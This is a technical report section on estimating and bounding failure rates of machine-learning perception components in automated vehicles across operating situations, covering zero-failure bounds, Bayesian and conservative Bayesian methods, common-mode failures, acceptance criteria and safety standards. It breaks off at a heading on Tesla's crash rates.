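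In 1934, Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of tests among situations: make each number proportional to *w*ᵢ√(*m*ᵢ(1 − *m*ᵢ)). In the second city, fog would get about 15% of the tests instead of 0.1%. With 100,000 tests, the standard error would fall to 0.02 points. Fog is hard to find, so engineers would probably run far fewer than 15,000 tests in it, but the rule still shows where extra tests would reduce the standard error most.

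In the weighted sum, an error in a situation's share is multiplied by the failure rate there, so the effect on the estimate is proportional to the error but small when all the rates are low or similar. This is compatible with two earlier results that seem to conflict. Pietrantuono and colleagues cite work by Musa in which the error in the reliability estimate was nearly always less than a fifth of the error in the profile, and a study by Chen and colleagues in which the two errors grew in proportion.

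### Why separate bounds add up to too much

A simple way to get an overall bound is to calculate a bound for each situation, multiply it by the situation's share and add the results. With a Bonferroni correction for the four situations, each bound needs 98.75% confidence. All four bounds then hold together at least 95% of the time, and when they do, the true overall rate is below their weighted sum. For the second city with exact shares, this gives 1.39%.

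This method is safe, but its bound is higher than necessary, because the overall rate can reach 1.39% only if the test produced unusually few misses in all four situations at once. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate gives 1.06%, but this relies on a symmetric approximation that is poor for fog, where there were only five misses.

A method called MOVER (method of variance estimates recovery) falls between the two. It takes the distance from each estimate to its ordinary 95% upper bound *u*ᵢ and combines the distances as if they were standard errors:

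upper bound = *M* + √(sum of *w*ᵢ²(*u*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²)

Using exact bounds for the four situations gives 1.14%. This is still an approximation, but it allows for the long upper tail in fog. *MOVER confidence intervals for a difference or ratio effect parameter* (2021) applies the approach to comparisons between groups in stratified studies, and distinguishes fixed weights from weights estimated from the same data. When there are only two situations, engineers can use a more specialized interval, such as the one in *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (2019).

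### A joint bound for tests without failures

If the component passes every test, Bishop and Povyakalo have a simpler solution. Let *p*ᵢ be the operational share of class *i* and *n*ᵢ the number of tests in it. At confidence 1 − α, the bound on the overall failure rate is

bound = largest value of (*p*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) × ln(1/α)

Only one class determines the result: the one with the fewest tests for its share of operation. The derivation has four steps.

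1. If the classes have failure rates *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the chance of passing every test is (1 − *q*₁) to the power *n*₁, times (1 − *q*₂) to the power *n*₂, and so on. The assessor rules out every combination of rates for which this chance is below α.
2. Since (1 − *q*)ⁿ is never larger than exp(−*qn*), every combination that survives step 1 also satisfies: sum of *q*ᵢ*n*ᵢ ≤ ln(1/α). At 95% confidence the limit is about 3.0. The replacement lets in a few extra combinations, which can only raise the bound.
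3. Write *d*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ for the amount class *i* adds to the overall failure rate. The condition becomes: sum of *d*ᵢ × (*n*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) ≤ ln(1/α). Each unit of overall failure rate in class *i* therefore uses up *n*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ of the limit.
4. To find the highest possible total, treat the classes as bins and fill the one with the smallest *n*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ first. A bin is full when *d*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ, which means that the component always fails in that class. If the limit runs out before the first bin is full, *d* = (*p*/*n*) × ln(1/α) for that class and zero for all the others.

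The limit runs out in the first bin if that class has at least ln(1/α) tests (three at 95% confidence, five at 99%). With fewer tests, the formula still gives a valid bound, but filling the bins one after another gives a tighter one. A class with no tests uses none of the limit, so its bin fills completely and its whole share counts as failures.

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the method with five classes and 3,000 tests, all of which passed. They then suppose that 10 percentage points of operation move from class 5 to class 3, which had only six tests.

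| Class | Tests | Share in test | Share after the move | Share divided by tests, after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.033% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 0.033% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 0.033% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.027% |

Before the move, every class has the same ratio, 1/3,000, and the 95% bound is 0.1%, as it is for a pooled test. After the move, the formula gives 1.7% × 3.0 = 5.1%. An exact numerical solution is lower, at 4.0%, because the approximation in step 2 is loose for a class with six tests. Both bounds are at least 40 times the original, even though the component has not failed.

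Adding separate bounds would again give a looser bound than necessary. With a Bonferroni correction, the five bounds before the move add up to about 0.7%, while the joint calculation gives 0.1%. If every class failed at its own 99% bound, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests would be 1% to the fifth power, or one in ten billion.

The increase after the move can be interpreted as the effect of having fewer tests. Class 3 has 51 times its former share, so the 3,000 tests count as only 3,000/51, or about 59. These are the six tests in class 3 and enough tests from each other class to match the new mix. Earlier researchers had suggested discarding tests in this way, and the derivation justifies it.

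Bishop and Povyakalo also criticize an older formula by Ehrenberger, which multiplies ln(1/α) by the sum of *p*ᵢ²/*n*ᵢ. They report that it gives 0.2% in this example, but the formula as printed gives 0.6%, which is still far below the correct 4.0%.

### Extra tests as insurance against a wrong profile

Engineers can keep the bound from rising by adding tests to a class whose share of operation may rise. The number to add is the total number of tests times the possible rise, which here is 3,000 × 10% = 300. With 306 tests in class 3, the bound stays at 0.1% if that class's share rises by 10 percentage points.

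Class 1 is then the weak point. If the 10 points move there instead, the bound is (17.8%/234) × 3.0, or about 0.23%. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.22%, apparently because of a misplaced digit.) Adding 300 tests to every class, 50% more testing in total, keeps the bound at 0.1% as long as no class's share rises by more than 10 points.

If engineers know only that no class will exceed some maximum share, every class needs (maximum share / target) × ln(1/α) tests. For five classes, a maximum of 50%, a target of 0.1% and 95% confidence, that is about 1,500 tests per class, or 7,500 in total. Very rare classes need fewer tests. Giving each of 50 such classes at least five tests adds at most 250 to the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence in a 0.1% target.

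The method assumes that the component never fails in the test. This suits reactor protection software, because a team that sees a failure corrects the software and starts the test again. The assumption seldom suits a pedestrian detector, because retraining doesn't produce one that never misses. For perception, the formula is therefore most useful for rarer events, such as a miss that lasts until the car can no longer stop, or for planning how to distribute tests.

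### A Bayesian model with separate conditions

Popov's model for automated cars allows for both accidents and an uncertain profile. Each operating condition has a Beta distribution for its accident rate per mile, and a Dirichlet distribution describes the share of miles driven in each condition. New miles update the shares, and the miles and accidents in each condition update its accident rate. Numerical integration then gives the distribution of the overall rate.

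In the five-car example from earlier in the report, the forecast gets worse even though the cars drive 500 miles without an accident.

| Condition | Starting share | Miles driven | Updated share | Starting rate per mile | Updated rate per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 127 | 22.8% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 10% | 123 | 22.2% | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 3 | 40% | 109 | 24.8% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 30% | 76 | 17.7% | 0.20% | 0.19% |
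| 5 | 10% | 65 | 12.5% | 0.25% | 0.21% |

Every rate falls, as it should after accident-free driving. But the weighted sum rises from 0.229% to 0.245% per mile. Updating the shares and the rates separately shows why:

| | Starting shares | Updated shares |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 0.229% | 0.306% |
| Updated rates | 0.195% | 0.245% |

With the starting shares, the accident-free miles lower the expected rate by 15%. The entire increase comes from the new shares, which more than double the weight of condition 1.

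By the variance formula, uncertainty about the shares accounts for only about 8% of the variance before the drive and 1% afterwards. An assessor could therefore be quite sure of the updated profile and still be wrong if the 500 miles don't represent future use.

The model also assumes that the accident rates in different conditions are independent. Popov and Pietrantuono et al. both acknowledge this as a limitation, because one fault may cause accidents in several conditions. If all five rates rose and fell together, the standard deviation before the drive of the overall rate would be about 0.17 percentage points instead of 0.08.

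### When test miles may change the profile

The new shares are justified only if the 500 miles are a fair sample of future driving. If the miles came from a test plan, the assessor should keep the starting shares and use the 0.195% figure.

There are reasons for doubt in Popov's example. One car drove exactly 20 miles in each of the five conditions, which looks more like a test plan than ordinary use. The cars also drove 127 of their 500 miles in condition 1, while the starting profile predicts about 50, with a standard deviation of 16. The difference is more than four standard deviations. Before accepting the update, an assessor should find out whether the starting profile was badly wrong or the cars were on unusual routes.

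Even ordinary trips may provide less information than their mileage suggests, because consecutive miles tend to share the same weather and type of road. Suppose the 500 miles count as only 50 independent observations of where the cars drive. The share of condition 1 then rises to 15% instead of 23%, and the expected accident rate falls to 0.215%, so the 500 accident-free miles improve the forecast after all.

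### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian model requires a complete prior distribution for every rate, and few assessors can defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the general form of Salako and Zhao's worst-case calculation for possibly correlated tests, requires much less. The assessor might state only that, before testing, there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal. CBI then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

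Zhao and colleagues extend the method to tests with failures. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the engineering goal and *p* for the failure rate in the claim, which is higher than ε. The worst prior has only two possible failure rates. After *n* tests without a failure, they are ε and a value just above *p*. Among the rates that meet the goal, ε is the least likely to produce a clean test, and among those that break the claim, one just above *p* is the most likely to. The confidence is then

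θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

An assessor who is 90% confident that a detector fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence after 830 demands without a failure. The ordinary bound requires 2,995 failure-free demands. The reduction comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, which the safety case has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that conventional checks of the car's safety monitor could provide the evidence.

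The assessor must also state the lowest possible failure rate, say 1 in a million. Under the worst prior, a good detector has this rate, so it would be very unlikely to fail. If the detector fails on the next demand, confidence therefore drops from 95% to about 2%, and restoring that confidence takes about 6,800 further demands without a failure.

### The dispute over pooled miles

Popov applied CBI to the 500 accident-free miles, ignoring driving conditions. The table compares the confidence that the accident rate is below each of three limits. The published figures for 0.2% and 0.3% are not the worst case, because he set the engineering goal at 0.1% but used the prior confidence for the higher limit. The recalculated column uses Zhao and colleagues' theorem with the correct limits.

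| Accident rate below | Before the miles | Pooled, full prior | CBI, published | CBI, recalculated | Separate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per mile | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.2% per mile | 41% | 56% | 54% | 41% | 36% |
| 0.3% per mile | 82% | 91% | 93% | 82% | 76% |

The published confidence of 93% should have raised suspicion, because a worst-case confidence cannot be higher than the one given by the full prior that supplies its inputs. Even the recalculated confidence is higher than that of the model with separate conditions, although the calculation was designed to be conservative.

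This result depends on using the 500 miles to update the profile. If the shares stay at their starting values, an approximate calculation for separate conditions gives 55% to 60% confidence in the 0.2% limit, so the 41% from CBI is conservative again. The example is a good argument against ignoring a real change of profile, but a weaker one against CBI itself.

Popov's other objection, which is serious for machine learning components, is that the method overreacts to accidents. With two accidents in the 500 miles, CBI gives a confidence of about one in a million that the rate is below 0.1%, compared with 2.2% when the conditions are treated separately. In a 2026 talk, Popov called the method too "brittle" for practical use.

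In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that a CBI result is conservative only for a particular claim, statistical model and set of data. They also show that the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior. An assessor who can defend a few more prior beliefs can therefore get a less conservative result.

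### What happens when the records lack detail

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine the related problem of logs that count failures without recording what kind they were. Their example is a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. They prove four theorems about the least confidence an assessor can justify, two for logs that record the kind of failure and two for logs that don't.

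Leaving out the kind of failure makes no difference if the monitor never fails, but it can matter a great deal after one failure. In one example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor meets a target of about one failure in 9 billion decisions. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. To return to 95% confidence, the assessor needs about a thousand times as many further correct decisions when the analysis includes the kind of failure as when it doesn't.

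That figure depends on each kind of failure having some minimum probability. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the two kinds combined, no amount of further success restores the confidence. This is because the worst prior may then give a good monitor zero probability of making this kind of mistake, so a single such mistake rules that monitor out.

When the records don't show which of the two kinds each failure was, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible split and use the lowest result. Two unlabelled failures leave three possibilities: both of one kind, both of the other, or one of each. The same approach works for situations. If a log records the number of demands in each of four situations but not which situations two failures occurred in, the assessor has ten possibilities to check.

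Salako and Muhammad reply to Popov that his CBI results would have been conservative if his analysis had included the operating conditions. That follows from the method's guarantee, but their theorems cover only part of his argument. His surprising result occurs without any accidents, a case in which, by their theorems, missing failure types do no harm. Those theorems concern two kinds of failure whose rates add up to the total, whereas operating conditions also have shares that can change. Their paper leaves missing details of operating modes, among other problems, for future work.

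Its results also support the complaint that the method is brittle. Because one failure can permanently reduce confidence to zero, the method is hard to use as the only basis for approving a component that will certainly fail again. It is still useful for finding out which beliefs an argument depends on.

### Choosing a method

The table assumes independent demands and a fixed list of situations. If a situation has no tests, the assessor should add its entire share to the bound.

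| Failures in the test | Operational profile | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Known, same as the test profile | Pooled bound, ln(1/α) divided by the number of tests | A later change of profile invalidates it |
| None | Known, different from the test profile | Bishop and Povyakalo's formula | One thinly tested situation can dominate the result |
| None | Uncertain | The same formula with the highest plausible share for each situation | If the highest shares come from a sample, they need part of the permitted error |
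| Some | Known | MOVER with an exact bound for each situation | Approximate; adding Bonferroni bounds is safer but gives a higher figure |
| Some | Uncertain | Popov's model with separate conditions | Needs defensible priors, and only representative demands may update the shares |
| None or few, with limited prior knowledge | Stable | Conservative Bayesian inference | Severe after a failure, and possibly optimistic if the data omit situations or kinds of failure |

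## Turning the estimates into a safety argument

A safety case has to bound harm, so an upper bound on a component's failure rate is not enough. Most pedestrians that a detector misses are not harmed, because they stay on the pavement or the detector finds them a moment later. The chance that a miss leads to a collision and the likely injuries also vary between situations, as the failure rate does.

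### From failures to harm

Werling and colleagues treat risk as expected harm. The calculation adds two factors to the weighted sum:

expected harm per demand = sum over all situations of (share of demands) × (failure rate) × (chance that a failure leads to harm) × (severity of the harm)

The same invented fleet encounters 93.4% of its pedestrians in the city by day, 6.2% in the city by night and 0.4% on motorways. Its detector misses 0.1%, 1% and 5% of them respectively. The table adds invented figures for what happens after a miss and shows events per billion pedestrians.

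| Situation | Misses | Chance that a miss leads to a collision | Collisions | Chance that a collision kills | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City by day | 0.93 million | 1 in a million | 0.93 | 5% | 0.05 |
| City by night | 0.62 million | 2 in a million | 1.25 | 10% | 0.12 |
| Motorway | 0.19 million | 10 in a million | 1.87 | 80% | 1.49 |
| All | 1.74 million | | 4.05 | | 1.67 |

Motorways account for 0.4% of the pedestrians, 11% of the misses and 90% of the deaths. Halving the misses in the city by day would cut the overall failure rate by 27% and the deaths by about 1%, while halving them on motorways would cut the failure rate by 5% and the deaths by 45%.

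The fleet encounters a billion pedestrians in about 520 million miles, so it would kill about 0.32 pedestrians per 100 million miles. An assessor should compare this with the rate at which human drivers kill pedestrians, not with the RAND figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which covers everyone who dies on the road.

The chance that a failure leads to harm also depends on who or what can step in. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that occasionally drifts out of its lane with a moderate steering movement. One such failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable if an attentive driver has a hand on the wheel, but the rate needs to be far lower if the driver is looking elsewhere.

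To put a bound on harm, engineers can reuse the methods for the overall failure rate, multiplying each situation's share by the chance and severity of harm. If those two factors are uncertain, they need bounds too. They tend to have weaker evidence behind them than the failure rates, because collisions are usually too rare to count. BMW's engineers estimated the remaining risk of their traffic-jam system by simulating hazardous scenarios with randomly drawn conditions, then checked how sensitive the result was to its inputs.

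Different errors need separate calculations. Paterson and colleagues mention a detector that confuses 30 mph and 60 mph signs. Reading 30 as 60 outside a school is much more dangerous than reading 60 as 30 on an empty road.

### When two components fail together

Suppose a car has two sensors and brakes if either one detects a pedestrian. Each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians in fog, which makes up 5% of operation, and 0.1% otherwise. On average, each misses 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.595%. Multiplying the two averages gives a joint failure rate of 0.0035%, which is much too low even if the sensors fail independently within each situation:

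in fog: 0.05 × 10% × 10% = 0.050%

otherwise: 0.95 × 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001%

The true joint rate is 0.050%, about 14 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from fog. If one sensor has missed a pedestrian, there is an 84% chance that the car is in fog, where the other sensor is also likely to miss.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) found this effect in software. Developers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, but some inputs are harder than others for every team. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result in terms of a difficulty θ, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. For two programs,

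chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

In the sensor example, the first term is 0.0035% and the second 0.0466%. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Littlewood and colleagues also recount an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On average, groups of three that voted on the answer were still about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions.

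Hughes (1987) built a similar model for hardware, with operating environments in place of inputs. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) illustrates it with an emergency cooling system that works if at least one of two pumps starts. If every pump fails in a tenth of environments and none fails in the rest, a second pump doesn't help. If a tenth of pumps fail in every environment, both pumps fail only 1% of the time. In both cases a single pump fails 10% of the time on average, so that average can't show whether a second pump is worth having.

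Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it is negative if the inputs that are hard for one program tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second sensor is a radar that misses 0.1% of pedestrians in fog and 0.62% otherwise. Its average is still about 0.595%, but the joint rate falls to 0.0011%. Engineers need the per-situation rates to see that adding the radar is much better than adding a second copy of the first sensor.

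All these joint rates assume independence within each situation, which is usually optimistic. Suppose each sensor independently misses half of the pedestrians in the thickest fifth of the fog and none in the rest. Each still misses 10% of pedestrians in fog, but both miss 5% of them, and the joint rate over all operation rises to 0.25%. Littlewood and colleagues expect such positive dependence in most classes of demand. They suggest that regulators use the figure calculated from independence within each class as a "claim limit", the lowest joint failure rate a developer may claim.

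A claim limit therefore cannot replace an upper bound. If the two sensors always missed the same pedestrians, the joint rate would be 0.595%. To support a figure between 0.050% and 0.595%, engineers have to record both sensors on the same demands and count the joint misses. Ten joint misses in 1,000 independent fog demands would give a 95% upper bound of 1.7% in fog. If the fog share and the single-sensor rates are known, the overall joint rate is at most 0.05 × 1.7% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.18%, even assuming that outside fog the second sensor detects none of the pedestrians the first one misses.

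A common shortcut is the β-factor, the chance that when one channel fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. Littlewood cites data in which it ranges from 7% to 40%. In the first sensor example it is 8%, but it would be only 1% if fog made up 0.1% of operation. It also rises when the sensors improve in good weather. If engineers eliminated every miss outside fog, each sensor's average failure rate would fall by 16% and the β-factor would rise to 10%, but the joint failure rate would barely change. A β-factor from one vehicle or region is therefore a poor estimate for another.

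### Choosing an acceptance rule

Kläs and colleagues mention two criteria for acceptable risk. A positive risk balance requires the system to cause less harm in total than the drivers it replaces. Minimum endogenous mortality limits how much a technology may add to a person's natural risk of death. A system can meet one criterion and fail the other, because the first concerns average risk and the second concerns the risk to each individual.

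Suppose a software update halves the misses on motorways and triples them in the city at night. The table gives deaths per billion pedestrians encountered in each situation, with invented figures for human drivers.

| Situation | Human drivers | Original software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|---|
| City by day | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| City by night | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Motorway | 500 | 400 | 200 |
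| All | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Under a limit on average risk, the update is clearly better because it reduces deaths by 30%. Rejecting it would lead to about one more death per two billion pedestrians. An average limit also lets engineers work on the failures that cause the most harm without first collecting thousands of demands in every rare situation.

The update fails if every situation has its own limit, set at the human figure. It would triple the risk to people who walk in the city at night, to one and a half times the risk from human drivers, while the benefit goes to people on motorways. Limits in every situation prevent this kind of transfer. They also keep the average below the human one under any mix of situations, as long as the list of situations is complete.

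Such limits can keep a car off the road because it exceeds the limit in one unimportant situation, even if it would save lives overall. The result also depends on how engineers divide up the situations, since splitting "city by night" into lit and unlit streets adds another limit to meet. Some developers may prefer to cap each situation's contribution to the total risk, but a rare situation can meet that cap even when the few people in it face a very high risk.

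A safety case can sensibly combine a strict limit on average risk with a looser ceiling in each situation. The ceiling protects individuals, and checking a ceiling ten times as high takes only about a tenth of the data. The estimates may also suggest a better option than accepting or rejecting the whole update. If the car can reliably identify which kind of road it is on, it could use the updated software on motorways and the original in the city, which would reduce deaths to 0.9 per billion pedestrians.

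A developer can meet a numerical limit and still leave easy improvements undone. Kläs and colleagues therefore add a separate argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They give the example of a device that warns operators of their own errors. Even if the device often fails to warn them, it may be better than nothing, so its numerical target may be easy to meet. To argue that the risk is ALARP, the developer must still improve the device as far as is practicable.

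### An argument for a numerical target

In the numerical part of their structure, Kläs and colleagues aim to show that unflagged, safety-related failures are rarer than a target. The developer first has to justify the target from the requirements on the whole system. Five quantities then determine whether the component meets it:

- *f*, an upper bound on the failure rate from tests;
- *l*, the share of test labels that are wrong;
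- *d*, a lower bound on the share of failures that a monitor flags during operation;
- *u*, the share of use that is out of scope;
- *e*, the share of out-of-scope use that a separate check catches.

unflagged failure rate ≤ (*f* + *l*)(1 − *u*)(1 − *d*) + *u*(1 − *e*)

The published formula uses 1 − *u* − *d* instead of (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*). In the stop-sign example, this makes the result too low by a negligible amount, about 0.00003 percentage points. The target in that example is 0.2%, and the table shows how each piece of evidence changes the largest acceptable value of *f*.

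| Evidence included | Largest *f* with perfect labels | Largest *f* with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also out-of-scope use of 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also a monitor that flags 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also a position check that catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The 30% is the lower bound, at 99.99% confidence, on the share of failures the monitor flags. In a test with about 200 failures, it flagged 85, or 42.5%. The label term assumes that every wrong label hides a failure. With tests alone, this term cuts the number of signs the detector may miss in 100,000 images from 148 to 63. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the share of wrong labels from disagreements between people who label the same data, although this will not reveal mistakes that all the labelers make.

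The two bounds have to share the permitted error, but at 99.99% confidence this barely changes the example's result. A more important limitation is that every term is an average over all operating conditions. Suppose 150 of the 200 failures happen in ordinary conditions, where the monitor flags 80, and 50 happen in rain at night, where it flags 5. If rain at night becomes twice as common, the number of unflagged failures rises from 115 to about 160. The monitor's average detection rate falls from 42.5% to 36%, although the monitor hasn't changed.

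### Contracts for each situation

In CUBICS, Herd and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS use contracts that give each situation its own guarantee, which keeps these differences visible. Engineers could use the pedestrian detector's guarantee as evidence for the assumptions in a planning component's contract, so they would not need a statistical model of the whole car. Herd and colleagues consider such a model infeasible, and expect safety cases to combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

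The contracts have no separate terms for wrong labels or out-of-scope use, which Kläs and colleagues include. Engineers can combine the two approaches by estimating the first three terms in each situation *i* and weighting them by its share of in-scope demands, *w*ᵢ:

unflagged failure rate ≤ (1 − *u*) × sum of *w*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ + *l*ᵢ)(1 − *d*ᵢ) + *u*(1 − *e*)

Neither group proposes this formula, but it follows directly from the two methods. It would show, for example, that labels are less reliable in fog or that the monitor catches little in rain at night. It requires a bound for every term in every situation. Adding these bounds gives a cautious total, as with any weighted sum of separate bounds.

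### Decisions the estimates can support

Herd and colleagues recommend improving the model when its performance is clearly below the requirement, and collecting more data when its performance looks adequate but the evidence is thin. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, although the model found only 5 of 22 people in those conditions, which is hardly adequate.

It is clearer to compare the limit for a situation with both a lower and an upper bound on the failure rate:

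- If the upper bound is below the limit, permit operation in the situation.
- If the lower bound is above the limit, restrict the operational design domain, improve the component or add a monitor. More data will probably only confirm the problem.
- If the limit lies between the bounds, collect more data and keep the car out of the situation in the meantime.

For the hypothetical detector that missed 5 of 100 pedestrians in fog, the 95% lower and upper bounds are 2.0% and 10.2%. A limit of 3% lies between them, so the engineers need more data. Suppose they test 400 more pedestrians and the observed rate stays at 5%. The bounds narrow to about 3.5% and 7%, so the detector has failed to meet the limit. Excluding fog from the operational design domain helps only if the car reliably recognizes fog.

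A monitor would have to flag at least 57% of the misses in fog to bring the upper bound from 7% to 3%, and the car would have to respond safely to each warning. Engineers would have to estimate the monitor's detection rate in fog specifically, because the monitor and the detector may fail on the same images.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a lead vehicle. The monitor compares incoming images of traffic signs with the training images. If the difference is statistically significant at the 1% level in any of the three colour channels, the system treats the sign reading as unreliable. A Bayesian network calculates the probability of each system state from this warning, the vehicle's speed, its distance from the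 vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. In the most serious state, the vehicle stops relying on the sign reader and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

With three channels, the monitor could raise false alarms on up to 3% of familiar inputs, even if each test is accurate. A safety case would have to include the risk from these unnecessary fallbacks. The monitor detects unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers, so it may also fail to raise an alarm when the component misreads a familiar-looking sign.

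Test results can also lead engineers to change the requirements. Paterson and colleagues describe an iterative process in which engineers identify the conditions where a component violates its requirements, revise the robustness requirements if necessary, and collect data to improve the model. The new version then needs its own estimates.

### When the argument expires

A change to the car or its surroundings rarely invalidates every estimate. The table is a reasonable starting point for deciding which ones to replace.

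| Change | Shares of situations | Failure rates | Chance and severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the component | Keep | Estimate again | Check whether misses last longer |
| New area | Estimate again | Check on local demands | Estimate again |
| Higher permitted speed | Check | Estimate again | Estimate again |
| Gradual drift in traffic or road signs | Estimate again | Check on recent demands | Check |

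After a fix, the cautious choice is again to restart the count, because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, as Littlewood and colleagues point out. Restarting is easier for a pedestrian detector than for a whole car, because engineers can replay recordings through the new version instead of driving the miles again. However, they need recordings that the developers have not used. If the developers retrained the detector on the 98 pedestrians it missed in rain at night, it may find nearly all of them and still miss 2% of new ones.

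After a small change to a model, engineers can compare the old and new versions on fresh recordings. Suppose the old version finds 2,995 pedestrians in one situation, each an independent demand, and the new version finds all of them too. With 95% confidence, the new version misses fewer than 0.1% of the pedestrians that the old one finds. Its failure rate is therefore less than 0.1 percentage points above the old version's, even if it also misses every pedestrian that the old version misses. If the old failure rate is itself a bound, engineers must split the permitted chance of error between the two bounds.

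Some developers do not control when their component changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier of a language model may update it without the application owner's agreement. They propose safety cases that are automatically updated with new test and monitoring results, with a registry of the versions that assessors have validated. New results help only if someone has decided in advance which results will suspend permission to operate. A contract that guarantees access to a fixed version would keep the estimates valid for longer.

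A car's old failure rates may still apply in a new area if each situation really is the same there. A small local sample can reveal a large difference but not a small one. If the detector finds all 300 pedestrians in a local sample collected at night in the rain, its failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 1%.

A safety case can expire, because the out-of-scope share grows as road signs and traffic gradually change. Suppose a component has a tested upper bound of 0.12%, the target is 0.2% and there is no monitor. If the out-of-scope share is 0.05% now and grows by 0.02 percentage points a year, their sum reaches the target after about 18 months. The developer would need new test data or a redefined scope before then.

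Monitoring may reveal a problem sooner, but it can be slow when failures are rare. Suppose a component has 5,000 demands a month in one situation and a failure rate of 0.1%, so engineers expect five failures a month. If they investigate after any month with at least 12 failures, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about one month in 180. If the failure rate doubles, they will still wait more than three months on average for a month with at least 12 failures. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

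### What the standards require

Current standards require developers to consider operating conditions but leave much of the calculation to them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a camera-based detector cannot see through fog. It calls the causes "functional insufficiencies", which include inadequate specifications and inadequate performance (ISO, 2022). Its guidance covers design, verification, validation and activities during operation.

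Werling and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 puts much more weight on driving scenarios than ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, and uses field monitoring to guide further development. For cars that drive without constant human supervision, ISO 21448 suggests deriving component requirements from a numerical limit on the whole vehicle's risk. Werling and colleagues criticize it for being vague about how to do this. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO is preparing a second edition, which reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

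ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning, with more emphasis on data and development tools. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that someone has already divided the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for its components. They object that the two older standards give no way to do this for cars whose driver may look away. ISO 26262 also accepts arguments from past use, but Herd and colleagues note that it does not explain how to make one for a component whose performance depends on context.

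UL 4600 applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is the standard's third and latest edition, and covers the principles, tools and lifecycle processes for building and evaluating a safety argument. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the safety case must address a particular application in a specified environment. A developer who moves a car from a dry city to a foggy one therefore has to revisit the argument, even if the software hasn't changed.

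The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010, and the third is close to publication. The second edition sets numerical targets for safety functions, but Kläs and colleagues observe that engineers apply them only to random faults, although software faults also contribute to the failure rate. The draft third edition revises the annex on "proven in use" and, according to IEC, adds requirements on common cause failures, which are directly relevant to redundant sensors. IEC has had the final draft of the software part since June 2026.

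## Judging a published safety record: automated driving

Companies that sell or run automated cars usually publish one crash rate beside a rate for human driving. To judge such a figure, a reader needs to know which miles it covers, how the company chose the comparison, how many crashes the rate is based on, which situations it combines and what the company left out.

The mileage used to calculate a crash rate needs as much checking as the crash count. In January 2017 the US regulator NHTSA announced that crashes with airbag deployment had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after the company installed Autosteer, a steering assistant. Researchers sued for the underlying data and tried to repeat the calculation. Their report, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim*, concludes that the result was not well-founded because of problems with the mileage recorded when the software was installed.

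### Tesla's crash rates with Autopilot on and off

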